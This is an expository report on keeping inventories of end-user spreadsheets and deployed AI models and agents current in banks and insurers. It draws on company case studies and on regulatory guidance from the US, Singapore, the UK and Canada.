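# Keeping Inventories of Deployed AI Models Current: Lessons from Spreadsheet Inventories in Large Organisations

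## What spreadsheet inventories and AI model inventories list, and who keeps them

Many large organisations keep an inventory of the spreadsheets they depend on. An inventory is a list with one entry per item, giving facts such as what the item does, where it is and who is responsible for it. Banks and insurers have kept such lists for about two decades, often starting after an auditor's remark or a change in the law. They now keep similar lists of AI models and agents. Some governments publish theirs, and a published list is called a public inventory.

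### End-user computing applications

Most of the spreadsheets on these lists are end-user computing (EUC) applications, which are spreadsheets, small databases or scripts that business staff build and run themselves, outside the IT department. *Defining and Adopting an EUC Policy* (Turner, 2019) describes the policy at Wesleyan, a British insurer. The policy covers any computing that the company's IT departments did not supply, acquire or support. At least nine in ten of the applications it covers are spreadsheets, and the rest include Access databases, business-intelligence reports and mobile apps.

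Staff build these tools because the official systems do not do what they need, or do not do it yet. At Wesleyan, an IT system might serve a department for decades until the department's needs changed. Requests to change the system took too long, so the department wrote a spreadsheet instead. In *Controlling End User Computing Applications*, Chambers and Hamill (2008) found a similarly long queue for IT work at a mid-sized international bank, where staff also put considerable manual effort into reports that the core systems could already produce.

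Firms want an inventory because spreadsheets often stay in use after the people who understand them have left. Mann, a developer who repairs spreadsheets for banks and insurers, describes in an article for BCS, the British professional body for IT, a fund-management model that only its developer understood and that turned out to give wrong results. At Wesleyan, a tip-off led Turner's team to a group of spreadsheets that only one person knew how to maintain, and that person was leaving within a month. The company found a trainee just in time. Chambers and Hamill also shared their inventory with the people reviewing the bank's IT strategy, because it showed where the core systems fell short.

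Firms do not try to list every file. *End User Computing*, a slide deck from the accounting firm Deloitte (Smith, 2013), says that a first inventory can turn up more than 10,000 EUC applications and that management can usually exclude most of them with basic judgement. Firms differ on how to choose which applications to list. Wesleyan grades each one from 1 to 3 on complexity and again on materiality, which is how much depends on the result. Chambers and Hamill distrusted complexity as a guide, because at a bank where single transactions exceed €1 billion even a simple spreadsheet can cause a large loss. Their bank listed an application if it met any of six tests, including use in financial reporting and transmission outside the bank.

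Firms also differ in what they count as one entry. Wesleyan's accounting operations team uses thousands of spreadsheets to process transactions, and the company assesses one of each kind. A single entry can stand for hundreds of files, so two firms with the same files can have inventories of very different lengths.

### A typical spreadsheet entry

The entry below is an invented example for an imaginary insurer. Its fields come mainly from the forms described by Turner and by Chambers and Hamill, and its two scores use Wesleyan's scales.

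| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Flood claims calculator |
| Purpose | Estimates what the insurer still expects to pay on household flood claims; finance copies the total into the quarterly accounts |
| Owner | M. Doyle, head of property claims |
| Location | Claims department's shared drive |
| Platform and version | Excel with macros, version 14 |
| Users | Six |
| Frequency of change | Monthly |
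| Complexity | 3: complex formulae, links to other files, or programming (1 would mean no calculations at all) |
| Materiality | 3: supports financial reporting (1 would mean day-to-day internal use) |
| Second person able to repair it | None |
| Last review | 12 March 2026; next due 12 March 2027 |

Some inventories include more detail. *End User Computing in AIB Capital Markets* (McGeady and McGouran, 2009) describes an Irish bank division where each business unit had to supply eighteen pieces of data per application and then discuss them at a workshop.

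Software can fill in part of such a form through a discovery scan, which automatically searches file stores, devices or networks for items that may belong on the inventory. *Managing Critical Spreadsheets in a Compliant Environment* (2008) lists what a scanning tool can report about a spreadsheet, including its location, creation date, last change date, and number of formulas and external links. The tool can also report an owner, but a file system typically records an account name, which may not belong to the person answerable for the file. Purpose and materiality have to come from someone who knows the work. Wesleyan collected them by self-assessment, which took around ten minutes per application in its pilots. Repeating this for thousands of files across dozens of departments takes a long time, and an article in CompAct (2013), an actuarial newsletter, describes inventorying as often among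 the most challenging and time-consuming parts of an EUC programme.

### A matching entry for an AI assistant

A spreadsheet keeps its data, formulas and macros largely in one file. An AI assistant has more separate parts, and an inventory needs a name for each. A base model is a trained AI model from which a supplier or firm makes other versions or products. A fine-tune is a base model that has been trained further, for example on a company's own letters. The scaffold is the software that gives the model instructions, memory and tools. A tool is a function the model can call, such as a database search. An agent is a model and scaffold that carry out tasks by taking actions in other systems. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) compares an agent to an instruction that someone gives once and that then runs whenever a schedule or event triggers it.

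The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, reviewed how selected banks managed AI in mid-2024 and published its observations in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024). The banks' inventories generally listed each model's purpose, scope of use, jurisdiction, dependencies, status and risk rating, along with the people responsible for it. Entries for models from outside suppliers might also list the provider, the model version and the endpoints, which are the addresses the bank's systems use to reach the model. A central reason for the inventories was to keep each model within its approved use, since a model that works in one country may perform poorly on another country's data. A small number of the banks still kept their AI inventory in a spreadsheet, which the authority considered more prone to outdated records.

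There is less evidence about what practitioners want from inventories of agents. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten practitioners and experts at companies expanding their use of agents. Nearly all wanted an inventory that shows which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. This near-unanimity is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because the sample is small and both authors work for Credo AI, an AI governance vendor. Their proposed "agent card" is still a useful guide to what an inventory could record. It covers the other systems an agent interacts with, how autonomously it acts, and evidence that it can reach only the data and tools it needs.

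The same imaginary insurer might describe an assistant like this:

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Claims letter assistant |
| Purpose | Drafts replies to policyholders who ask about a claim |
| Owner | S. Whitlock, head of customer service |
| Technical owner | R. Hale, claims systems |
| Location | A panel inside the claims system; the model runs on the provider's servers |
| Base model | A commercial language model from an outside provider |
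| Version | The provider's release of 4 May 2026 |
| Fine-tune | Further training in June 2026 on 8,000 of the insurer's past letters |
| Scaffold | Instruction text, version 9; memory limited to the current claim; access to policy wordings |
| Tools | Search the claims database; save a draft to the claim file |
| Autonomy | Staff read and send every letter |
| Risk rating | High: personal data, and direct effect on customers |
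| Status | Active |
| Last review | 20 July 2026 |
| Expiry | 31 January 2027 unless the owner renews it |

Different people control the parts in this entry. The provider decides when to replace the May release, the insurer's data scientists decide when to repeat the fine-tuning, and someone in claims systems can rewrite the instruction text in an afternoon. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which sets out minimum governance for smaller companies, recommends formal change management for prompts, models, tools and the sources from which an agent retrieves information. It is hard to decide whether changing any one of these makes a new model, which would need a new entry.

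The model's version can also be hard to obtain. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the features of deployed agents, has a field for the underlying model's name but includes the checkpoint, the model's exact saved state, only where it is available. A firm that buys an assistant from a supplier may also have to leave the version blank.

The expiry date comes from *Who Can Say No?*, which proposes that an agent stop on a set date unless someone renews it. The spreadsheet entry has a review date, and the flood claims calculator keeps working if everyone forgets the review. If everyone forgot to renew the agent, it would switch off and its users would presumably complain.

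### Keepers, owners and users

The inventory keeper is the central team that maintains the list, such as operational risk, data governance or IT. The owner is the named person responsible for one listed item. A user is anyone who works with the item, whether or not they own it or know that an inventory exists. One person can be both owner and user, which is common with spreadsheets.

At AIB Capital Markets, the division that McGeady and McGouran describe, an EUC co-ordinator maintains the register. The bank's policy makes business owners responsible for the integrity of their applications and IT responsible only for the surrounding technical framework. McGeady and McGouran explain that responsibility is split this way because business managers do not want to give up control of their applications and IT does not want to adopt software it did not help build. Some firms divide ownership further.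 Mann recommends recording a business owner and a technical owner for each EUC application, and *The Integrator Advantage* recommends the same pair for agents.

Under this arrangement, the keeper can see that an entry exists, but only the owner and the users can see whether it is still accurate. Firms try to address this with attestation, a periodic statement by an owner that an entry is still correct. Each month, Wesleyan's data governance team lists the applications due for their annual review and asks the manager who owns each one to confirm that it is still in use and fit for purpose.

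Lemon and Ferguson (2010), in *A Practical Approach to Managing Spreadsheet Risk in a Global Business*, observed that staff create spreadsheets every day and replace or retire them almost as often, and that the people responsible for the inventory are often not the people who use the files. Both could also be true of AI models and agents, which is the reason for comparing the two kinds of inventory.

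### Four ways an inventory goes wrong

Suppose a claims handler at the imaginary insurer builds a spreadsheet in January to track storm damage for a few weeks. By autumn the finance team is copying its total into a monthly report, and nobody has told the inventory keeper. The spreadsheet is an unlisted item, something in use that the inventory does not contain. The firm chooses to leave out files that fall below its threshold, but this one crossed the threshold without anyone noticing.

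A dead entry is an entry for something no longer in use. If the insurer buys a new reserving system in May and staff stop opening the flood claims calculator, the calculator's entry stays on the list until someone removes it. Dead entries inflate the count and take up the keeper's time with reminders about files that no one opens.

An entry can also name the wrong owner. M. Doyle moves to the pensions division in August, but the calculator's entry still names Doyle, so the next review request goes to someone who can no longer answer it. Smith's slides list unclear ownership among the common problems with EUC applications, along with the loss of the original design and intent through staff turnover.

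The remaining kind of error is an entry that is out of date because its item has changed. S. Whitlock reviews the letter assistant in July, when every field is correct. In October a developer adds a tool that lets the assistant send letters itself, but the entry still lists staff as sending every letter. The name, owner and location are still correct, so a quick check would miss the error. The provider could cause the same kind of error by replacing the May release, even if nobody at the insurer changed the assistant.

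Attestation catches errors in existing entries better than it catches missing entries. Wesleyan's returns, particularly in the first quarter of 2019, revealed applications that departments had retired and others that had new owners. Owners can report only the changes they know about. If an item is unlisted, there is no entry to confirm and nobody to ask about it. Chambers and Hamill found several highly critical applications that no manager had listed because no one felt they owned them. Others had become so much a part of daily work that staff no longer thought of them as applications.

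### The evidence on inventories

Evidence about why inventories go out of date, and what keeps them current, comes from four kinds of source. Regulators' rules set out what firms should list, but they are a poor guide to what firms do list. Company case reports describe in the most detail how an inventory works in practice, but the people who ran the projects usually wrote them, as Turner, McGeady and McGouran, and Chambers and Hamill did. Scans and surveys estimate how many items are unlisted, though companies that sell inventory software fund some of them. Incident reports can connect a poor record with a loss, but only for failures that became public.

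Outsiders can compare public inventories from year to year, but the form can change between editions. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) found that the 2025 edition dropped questions from 2024 about computing resources, documentation and human involvement. Information about a system can therefore disappear from the inventory even when the system hasn't changed.

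Measurements of AI models in use show how fast the models on an inventory change. Engineering designs describe systems that could keep an inventory current automatically, but even a sound design may not have been used at any firm for a full year.

Any judgement about what keeps an inventory current has to rest on comparisons between organisations that also differ in size, staff and how closely regulators watch them, because none of this evidence comes from a controlled experiment. Such an experiment might assign some departments to yearly attestation and others to monthly scans, then count the errors in each inventory.

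## What financial regulators ask firms to list

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Act gave many companies a strong reason to list their spreadsheets, although it does not mention spreadsheets. Section 404 requires the managers of a listed company to assess every year whether its controls over financial reporting work. At many companies, figures passed through spreadsheets on their way into the accounts. Managers had to identify those spreadsheets before they could assess the controls on them.

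In July 2004 the accounting firm PwC published *The Use of Spreadsheets*, a paper on how to meet section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. PwC recommended that companies start with an inventory of every spreadsheet that supports financial reporting. Each entry would give the spreadsheet's name, the amounts it calculates, the departments that build and use it, and how often people change it. The company would then judge how important and complex each spreadsheet was, decide which controls that spreadsheet needed, check which were already in place, and plan how to close the gaps.

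A list made for section 404 covers only what feeds the accounts. The imaginary insurer's underwriters might set prices with a spreadsheet that finance never uses. A mistake in it could cost the company a great deal, but the spreadsheet would not belong on the list. PwC's paper was only advice from an accounting firm, and companies could comply with the Act in other ways.

### US guidance on models, 2011 to 2026

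Bank regulators took up inventories as part of their work on models, such as the formulas that estimate how likely a borrower is to default. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from wrong or misused models. Banks usually call this guidance SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve's number for it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the third federal bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017.

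On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which appears in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance has only two sentences on inventories and is much less specific than the old.

| Point | 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) | 2026 guidance (SR 26-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Models to include | In use, under development or recently retired | Under development or in use |
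| Who keeps the list | A specific party responsible for a firm-wide inventory | Not specified |
| Contents | Purpose, restrictions on use, inputs, outputs, last update, people responsible and validation dates, among others | Enough information to understand the risks of the models, individually and together |
| Variants of a model | A separate entry for any variant that needs its own validation | Not specified |
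| Regular review | Each model at least once a year | Frequency depends on the model's purpose, method and changes, among other things |

A bank can keep retired models on its inventory for a year or two, marked as retired, so that anyone who finds one still running can see that it should have stopped. If the inventory keeper deletes the entry instead, someone has to work out again what the model is and who was responsible for it.

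Losing the annual review may do more harm to the accuracy of inventories. A yearly review, like Wesleyan's annual attestation, gives a bank a regular chance to notice incorrectly listed owners and obsolete entries. The OCC had begun to relax this expectation before 2026. Its bulletin on the new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), cites an earlier clarification that community banks did not have to validate their models every year.

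The agencies also changed how firmly they recommend an inventory. In 2011 they told banks that they should maintain one, while SR 26-2 describes a comprehensive set of information on models as "common industry practice". The agencies examine banks, so they are well placed to observe this, but they give no figures for how many banks keep an inventory or how accurate the entries are. A bank could follow common practice and still have an inventory with many outdated entries.

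SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and the agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. According to a footnote, however, they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. A bank would therefore not be at fault merely for having no inventory, but if a model caused a loss, the bank might find it harder to show that it had managed the model properly.

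The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely on many or complex models, or whose business goes beyond traditional community banking.

### Which spreadsheets and AI systems SR 26-2 covers

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates from data. They exclude simple arithmetic, like that in spreadsheets, and rule-based software that does not use such theory.

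Suppose a large, listed US bank has two spreadsheets and two AI systems. One spreadsheet adds up branch costs for the quarterly accounts, and the other uses a statistical formula to estimate losses on loans. One AI system scores card payments for signs of fraud without generating any text, and the other uses a language model to draft letters to customers. The loan-loss spreadsheet and the fraud system count as models under SR 26-2. The branch-cost spreadsheet does not, although Sarbanes-Oxley gives the bank a reason to list it. The letter-drafting system is outside SR 26-2 and has no connection with the accounts.

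The definition shortens the list, but the bank still has to search widely. A file's name and location seldom show whether it contains a statistical method, so someone has to find and open the file before leaving it out. Later edits can also change whether a file counts as a model. If an analyst adds a forecasting formula to the branch-cost spreadsheet in March, the spreadsheet may become a model while its name, owner and location stay the same.

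In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The letter assistant is therefore outside the guidance. In the same footnote, the agencies add that a bank's own risk management and governance should guide its controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. The bank is still responsible for the letter assistant, but it has to decide whether to list it and what to record.

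Commentators disagree about how much this leaves open. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, a contributed article in American Banker, argues that the agencies left these systems out because no fixed framework could keep pace with them, and that existing expectations about managing risk still apply. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, also in American Banker, puts more emphasis on how much bankers must now work out for themselves, especially for agents. Both readings fit the footnote. The second is more pressing for someone keeping an inventory, because a general duty to manage risk doesn't settle whether an assistant with three different sets of instructions needs one entry or three.

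### What has followed since April 2026

In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. As of early December 2026 there was no clear sign that they had. They had previously requested comments on how banks used and governed AI in March 2021, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks' Use of AI, Machine Learning* (2021).

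Examiners have begun to ask about AI in routine bank examinations, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). A bank needs something like an inventory to answer such questions reliably, even if no guidance mentions one. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, may ask as well. In September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

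In November the OCC (2026) issued a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use "super intelligence", which is what it now calls AI, following an executive order. The framework mainly covers generative and agentic systems, because SR 26-2 already covers the rest. It therefore addresses much of what the April footnote left out, but only for banks the OCC supervises.

The law firm Morrison Foerster summarised the framework in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Before a bank deploys an agent, and again after any material change, it may document:

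- what the agent should and should not do
- who or what may start it
- which data and systems it may reach
- which actions it could take
- when a person must review or suspend it.

The inventory may link these limits to the agent's owner, origin, level of autonomy, monitoring arrangements, and plans for carrying on if it fails. The OCC also suggests that a "complete inventory" may support governance, as may a person with authority to approve or stop a system at important stages.

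Documenting an agent again after a material change would catch an error that a yearly review can miss. For example, giving the imaginary insurer's letter assistant its sending tool would have prompted an update. But someone has to recognise the change as material and tell the keeper. The framework's wording is also permissive throughout, and Morrison Foerster point out that it sets no expectations for banks and creates no enforceable requirements.

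The federal agencies spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance, but some state attorneys general want Congress to adopt stricter rules, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

### Singapore, the United Kingdom and Canada

Singapore's scope is much broader. On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, which apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, as Tan (2026) reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, confirms in its timeline that the guidelines include generative AI and agents. The letter assistant would be covered at a bank of any size.

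The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) developed the guidelines over about two years, starting from what banks already did. Its 2024 review, *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*, encouraged other financial institutions to refer to the practices of the banks it studied. In November 2025, MAS proposed guidelines that set expectations for "firm-wide AI inventories", according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. Firms could comment until the end of January 2026.

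In March 2026, before the guidelines were final, MAS announced a handbook from MindForge, an industry consortium of 24 organisations that include banks, insurers and capital market firms (Digital Policy Alert). The handbook covers traditional, generative and agentic AI (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector*, 2026). Its structure follows the draft guidelines, and it places inventories in the part on risk management. That part covers how to identify where a firm uses AI, assess how much each use matters, and build the systems and procedures that an inventory needs (Rajah & Tann, *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*). The handbook also includes case studies from the participating firms. Since those firms helped to write it, it probably reflects practice at large institutions with staff to spare for the work.

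The expectations on oversight and risk management systems take effect in October 2027, and those on controls over the life of an AI system follow in October 2028. If the final guidelines keep the draft's arrangement, firms will need their inventories by the first date, a year before they need the controls through which the inventory keeper would learn of changes to a system. An inventory completed in October 2027 could be well out of date by October 2028 unless the firm introduces some of those controls early.

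MAS also holds firms accountable for AI that other companies develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). This makes the inventory harder to complete because a supplier can add an AI feature to software that a firm bought years ago for another purpose. The firm's purchasing records would show the software but not the new feature. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on whether firms need further guidance on agents.

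The United Kingdom's guidance falls between the American and Singaporean approaches. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, set out its expectations in supervisory statement SS1/23. Since May 2024 the statement has applied to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. The PRA expects these banks to keep a comprehensive inventory that, among other things, compares each model's intended use with its actual use. To make that comparison, someone has to ask the users what they now do with the model.

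The PRA defines a model more broadly than American regulators do. Its definition allows qualitative output, which makes it easier to count a system that produces text as a model. The PRA also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based calculations that affect important decisions, even when these are not models. These calculations could include a large spreadsheet with no statistical theory behind it.

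Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027. It covers insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods. Under the guideline, institutions should identify and track all models in use or recently decommissioned. Canada has kept the expectation about retired models that the US agencies dropped.

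### Short lists and long lists

These regulators disagree about how much belongs on an inventory, as do the people who run spreadsheet programmes. The main argument for a short list is that it takes less work to maintain. At Wesleyan's ten minutes per application, one round of self-assessment for the 10,000 applications in Smith's slides would take almost 1,700 hours, about a working year for one person. A list of 500 would take about 83 hours. The figures come from different firms. They also leave out the time spent chasing owners who do not reply, so a long list would probably take more time than this estimate.

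Long lists also tire the people who have to confirm them. An owner who could check five important entries properly is likely to approve two hundred mostly trivial ones all at once. The inventory's keeper then has little reason to trust the attestations, even though every entry has a recent one.

Industry groups have asked for flexibility in making these choices. In comments to the White House science office, the Consumer Bankers Association (CBA, 2025) urged the US government to clarify how model risk guidance applies to AI and to take a risk-based approach that favours innovation. According to Tan, MAS found "strong support" among respondents to its consultation for guidelines proportionate to risk. This preference is to be expected, since firms would bear the cost of a long list, but that doesn't make the argument about upkeep wrong.

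The case for a long list is that nobody can predict which items will become important, as the storm-damage spreadsheet did. If a firm lists only what is important today, it has no entry to update when something else becomes important.

This argument is stronger for AI because a small change in permissions can greatly increase the harm a system could do. The OCC gives the example of a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. A list based on technical complexity might include the drafting model and miss the agent. SR 26-2's definition has this weakness because it requires a complex method and excludes rule-based software.

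Even so, SR 26-2 contains a sensible compromise. Banks may treat some models as immaterial, and the agencies suggest that managing these may consist of identifying them and monitoring their performance and the conditions that could make them material. A bank can do this only if it has recorded these models somewhere. The agencies also accept that some entries may contain less information than others.

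A firm could keep a short entry for everything it finds and a full entry for the items that matter most. For a spreadsheet, the short entry might give only its name, owner, location and the reports that use its results. For an agent, it would need to include the systems the agent can reach and the actions it can take. Whoever keeps the inventory would ask for a full entry when one of these facts changed, for example when a spreadsheet started to supply figures for the accounts or an agent became able to send payments.

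This arrangement seems better than either a short list or a long one with the same detail for every item, but it depends on the short entries staying accurate. They have fewer fields to go wrong, some of which software can check, but an owner's name can go out of date as easily in a short entry as in a full one. None of the regulators has published a comparison of error rates under the different approaches.

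## Case reports from firms that built spreadsheet inventories

People who built spreadsheet inventories have published four detailed accounts of their work, at a mid-sized international bank, a division of a large Irish bank, a global energy company and a British insurer. In each organisation, they depended on managers elsewhere to tell them which spreadsheets existed and what had changed.

### Two banks ask their managers

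The international bank's project began when its external auditors remarked that it relied heavily on complex spreadsheets, particularly to produce its accounts. The bank replaced the most criticised spreadsheet, but the wider problem remained and involved several departments. The operational risk department began gathering information about end-user computing (EUC) applications, IT started a dedicated project, and a steering committee of department heads met every month.

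Chambers and Hamill sent every manager a template and asked them to list their critical applications. The template covered much the same facts as the sample spreadsheet entry given earlier, plus whether anyone checked the application's quality. The project team then combined the replies into the bank's first inventory of this kind.

Getting managers to reply took a lot of effort, and even then Chambers and Hamill were not sure they had heard about every important application. The missing ones included the ownerless applications described earlier. Managers also needed help to judge what was critical, and some declared too many applications and others too few. The team had to compare the lists to remove duplicates and settle who owned what. Few managers felt responsible for the problem, because they believed their own applications were well controlled or unimportant.

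The bank had divided the work between three departments, and nobody was responsible for the whole. Operational risk owned the policy, IT owned the standards that critical applications had to meet, and internal audit was supposed to enforce them. When Chambers and Hamill looked into software that could scan for spreadsheets, IT was willing to run it, but it was unclear who would take charge of it or pay for it. Everyone agreed that managers owned the risks of their own applications, but in the end neither operational risk nor IT would take on the remaining work of maintaining the inventory, training staff and coordinating the rest. After a change of executives, the project lost its support and the bank suspended it.

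Chambers and Hamill concluded that finding applications and reducing their risks were both hard, but that the main difficulty was getting an organisation to agree on how to manage them. Their project is good evidence that this difficulty can make a project fail, but weaker evidence that finding applications matters less. The bank never used a scanning tool, so Chambers and Hamill could not know how many applications the managers had left out. A team with secure funding that found hundreds of unlisted files might have ranked the problems differently.

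AIB Capital Markets, an Irish division of AIB Group, found someone to coordinate the work. The division contained the group's treasury, investment banking, corporate banking and asset management businesses. The group employed more than 22,000 people and had had an end-user computing (EUC) policy since 2004, but controls varied from place to place. In 2006 the division's IT architecture team published a strategy that included an inventory.

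The project team visited every business unit and briefed people at all levels, starting with the management board. Each unit then supplied contacts, who filled in the eighteen-item form and discussed it at a workshop with a member of the team and an outside consultant. McGeady and McGouran let the contacts decide which applications were critical, because the team could not judge that for them. In some areas executives made the decision later. The consultant wrote a report on each workshop, and the contact checked it for mistakes before the team added the application to the inventory.

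The division ended up with about five times as many critical EUC applications as "Sox Tier-1" applications, presumably those that matter most for Sarbanes-Oxley. An inventory that covered only the accounts would therefore have left out most of what the division considered critical. The ratio varied between departments. McGeady and McGouran withhold the actual numbers for confidentiality.

AIB Capital Markets assigned one full-time and two part-time employees to the project, and the consultancy supplied a project manager and six analysts, making ten people in all. The consultants left in December 2007. The EUC co-ordinator stayed on, in roughly the role that nobody at the other bank would accept, and keeping the inventory accurate was now one part of that job. McGeady and McGouran do not provide an error count from a year or two later, which would have been very useful.

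### An energy company lets owners edit the inventory

The energy company used thousands of spreadsheets in production, trading, marketing and finance. Over a few years, several spreadsheet errors came to the attention of senior executives, who ordered the whole group to fix the problem. The company set out to list EUC applications that significantly affected financial reporting in any part of the business, and those in the trading business that could cause large operational losses.

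The company introduced an online inventory where owners could register new applications and correct existing entries without going through the inventory keeper. Line managers could look up the applications listed for their business processes. The company also ran training campaigns, and its internal control and operational risk teams monitored the inventory.

Lemon and Ferguson write that these measures together improved the management of the inventory "considerably", but they give no before-and-after figures. They also worked for Protiviti, the consultancy the company had hired to help with the project, so they had a reason to present it as a success. Even if the improvement was large, it would be hard to say how much came from letting owners edit the entries, since the training and monitoring could have had the same effect.

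Better figures exist for the time needed to bring listed applications up to standard. The company judged about 700 financial and 200 operational applications to be the most critical. For each one, the project team compared the file with the company's requirements, repaired it, arranged an independent check, and met the owner to explain how to maintain the new controls. This took three to five person-days per file on average. For 900 applications, that comes to 2,700 to 4,500 person-days, or roughly 12 to 20 years of work for one person.

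Owners also had to record every change in a log inside the file, and someone independent had to review any change to how the spreadsheet worked. Lemon and Ferguson admit that manual logs are prone to break down over time, because there is no simple way to tell whether people are keeping them. The company later bought software to track changes to its most critical spreadsheets. An inventory that owners edit has much the same weakness, because if an owner forgets to update an entry, nothing in the entry shows it.

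### An insurer asks every month

Wesleyan, a British insurer with about 1,500 staff, had updated its EUC policy in 2012 because of Solvency II, the European Union's rules on insurers' capital and risk management. Its data governance department later decided the policy needed further changes. The company had not suffered a loss from a spreadsheet and wanted to avoid one.

Turner and his colleagues built their inventory by asking managers and their specialists, who already knew which applications they relied on. The alternative was to scan the whole file store and then find the owner of each likely candidate. Turner thought this impractical, since there could be several million files, of which only a few were in current use and fewer still needed an assessment. Asking avoided that sorting, but it meant that an application could reach the inventory only if a manager thought of it and chose to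 report it.

The team tested its method in two finance departments, which submitted 20 applications each over five weeks. In April 2018 it presented the policy to a meeting of about 200 managers and sent them all a short form to return by the end of June. Each manager had to pick the process in their department with the most complex calculations or the greatest effect on the business, and score it. A green result required no further action, while an amber or red one required a full assessment of the department's applications and a plan to fix any problems. The last replies came in at the end of July, after the team had walked around the building to find the managers who had not answered.

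Forty-six managers replied that they had nothing to assess. Another 69 replied that someone else's return covered their area, which is reliable only if the other manager agrees. Of the returns Turner counted, 108 (81%) indicated negligible risk. Many of these were probably correct, since some departments use spreadsheets only for simple lists. But the managers scored themselves, and the score determined how much work they would have to do. Turner remarks that departments with negligible risk need take no action "unless they get caught out", at which point they become keen to comply.

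By November the inventory contained 158 applications. Eight had a red rating, 14 amber, 116 green and 20 blue, the lowest level of concern. Seven departments held 85% of the applications. If the important spreadsheets are concentrated there, the inventory keeper could cover most of the list by staying in touch with seven managers. The concentration could also partly reflect where the team looked hardest, since both pilots were in finance and the team sent the full assessment only to departments with an amber or red result.

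In accounting operations, the count depended heavily on effort. The team submitted eight assessments in 2018 and had reached 60 by May 2019. It was working through spreadsheets it already had, so the increase is weak evidence of how many new ones its staff had built.

In reply to the monthly requests, owners then reported the retirements and changes of owner mentioned earlier. Turner learned of the spreadsheets with a departing maintainer only from the tip-off, because the formal process had missed them. The manager had not necessarily hidden anything.

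Departments reacted to the policy very differently. Turner expected one manager to resist but found her eager to help, because the policy gave her a way to justify replacing her department's system. Resistance was greatest when a weakness had to go on the company's risk register, which is separate from the inventory. Internal audit tracks the register's entries, and executives eventually see them.

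### Who knows, who does the work and who gains

Suppose an analyst at the imaginary insurer changes the flood claims calculator so that it also estimates storm claims. The calculator's owner may hear about the change at the next team meeting, but the inventory keeper, who works in another department, will find out only if the analyst or the owner reports it. The calculator works equally well whether or not they do. Reporting the change means filling in a form and perhaps repeating some tests, and it mainly benefits the keeper, the auditors and the executives who use the inventory.

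This is an old problem with software that depends on contributions from many people. In *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, Grudin (1988) examined software that groups use together, known as computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW) tools. One of his examples is a program that schedules meetings by finding a time when everyone is free. The manager who calls the meeting benefits, but the program works only if all the other participants keep an electronic calendar, which many would not otherwise do. If enough of them don't, the program shows them as free at every hour and schedules meetings they cannot attend.

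Grudin argues that applications like this fail partly because they require extra work from people who don't benefit from them. He adds that the managers who approve them tend to notice the advantages for people like themselves and underestimate the work for everyone else. Someone designing an inventory form with eighteen fields could easily make the same mistake.

Filling in the form is often the smallest part of what an owner takes on by listing a spreadsheet. AIB Capital Markets charged each business area a price per application for documenting and testing its listed applications. Owners at the energy company had to help with repairs and then keep up the new controls. At Wesleyan, a red rating meant fixing the problem within a month or before the application's next run, whichever was later. These rules are reasonable, since a firm lists applications to make them safer, but each gives owners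 a reason to declare fewer applications or understate their importance. A charge per application also gives them a reason to combine several spreadsheets in one entry.

An owner may also lose control of the application. Zimmermann, Rentrop and Felden (2017), in *A Multiple Case Study on the Nature and Management of Shadow Information Technology*, studied systems that staff at three companies had set up outside the IT department. After detecting these systems, the companies decided in 62% of cases to re-engineer the system or move some of the related work to IT. This may well have been good for the companies, but someone who built a spreadsheet to avoid a long wait for IT might prefer that nobody found it.

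The balance of costs and benefits depends on what has changed:

| Change | Who knows first | What reporting it involves | Who gains most from the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds an important spreadsheet | The builder | A full form, and possibly tests and repairs | The keeper and the auditors |
| People stop using a spreadsheet | Its users | A short reply | The owner, who no longer has to review it |
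| An owner moves to another job | The owner and their manager | A short reply | The old owner, who gives up the responsibility |
| A user makes a spreadsheet more complex | That user | A new assessment, and possibly a worse rating | The keeper and the auditors |

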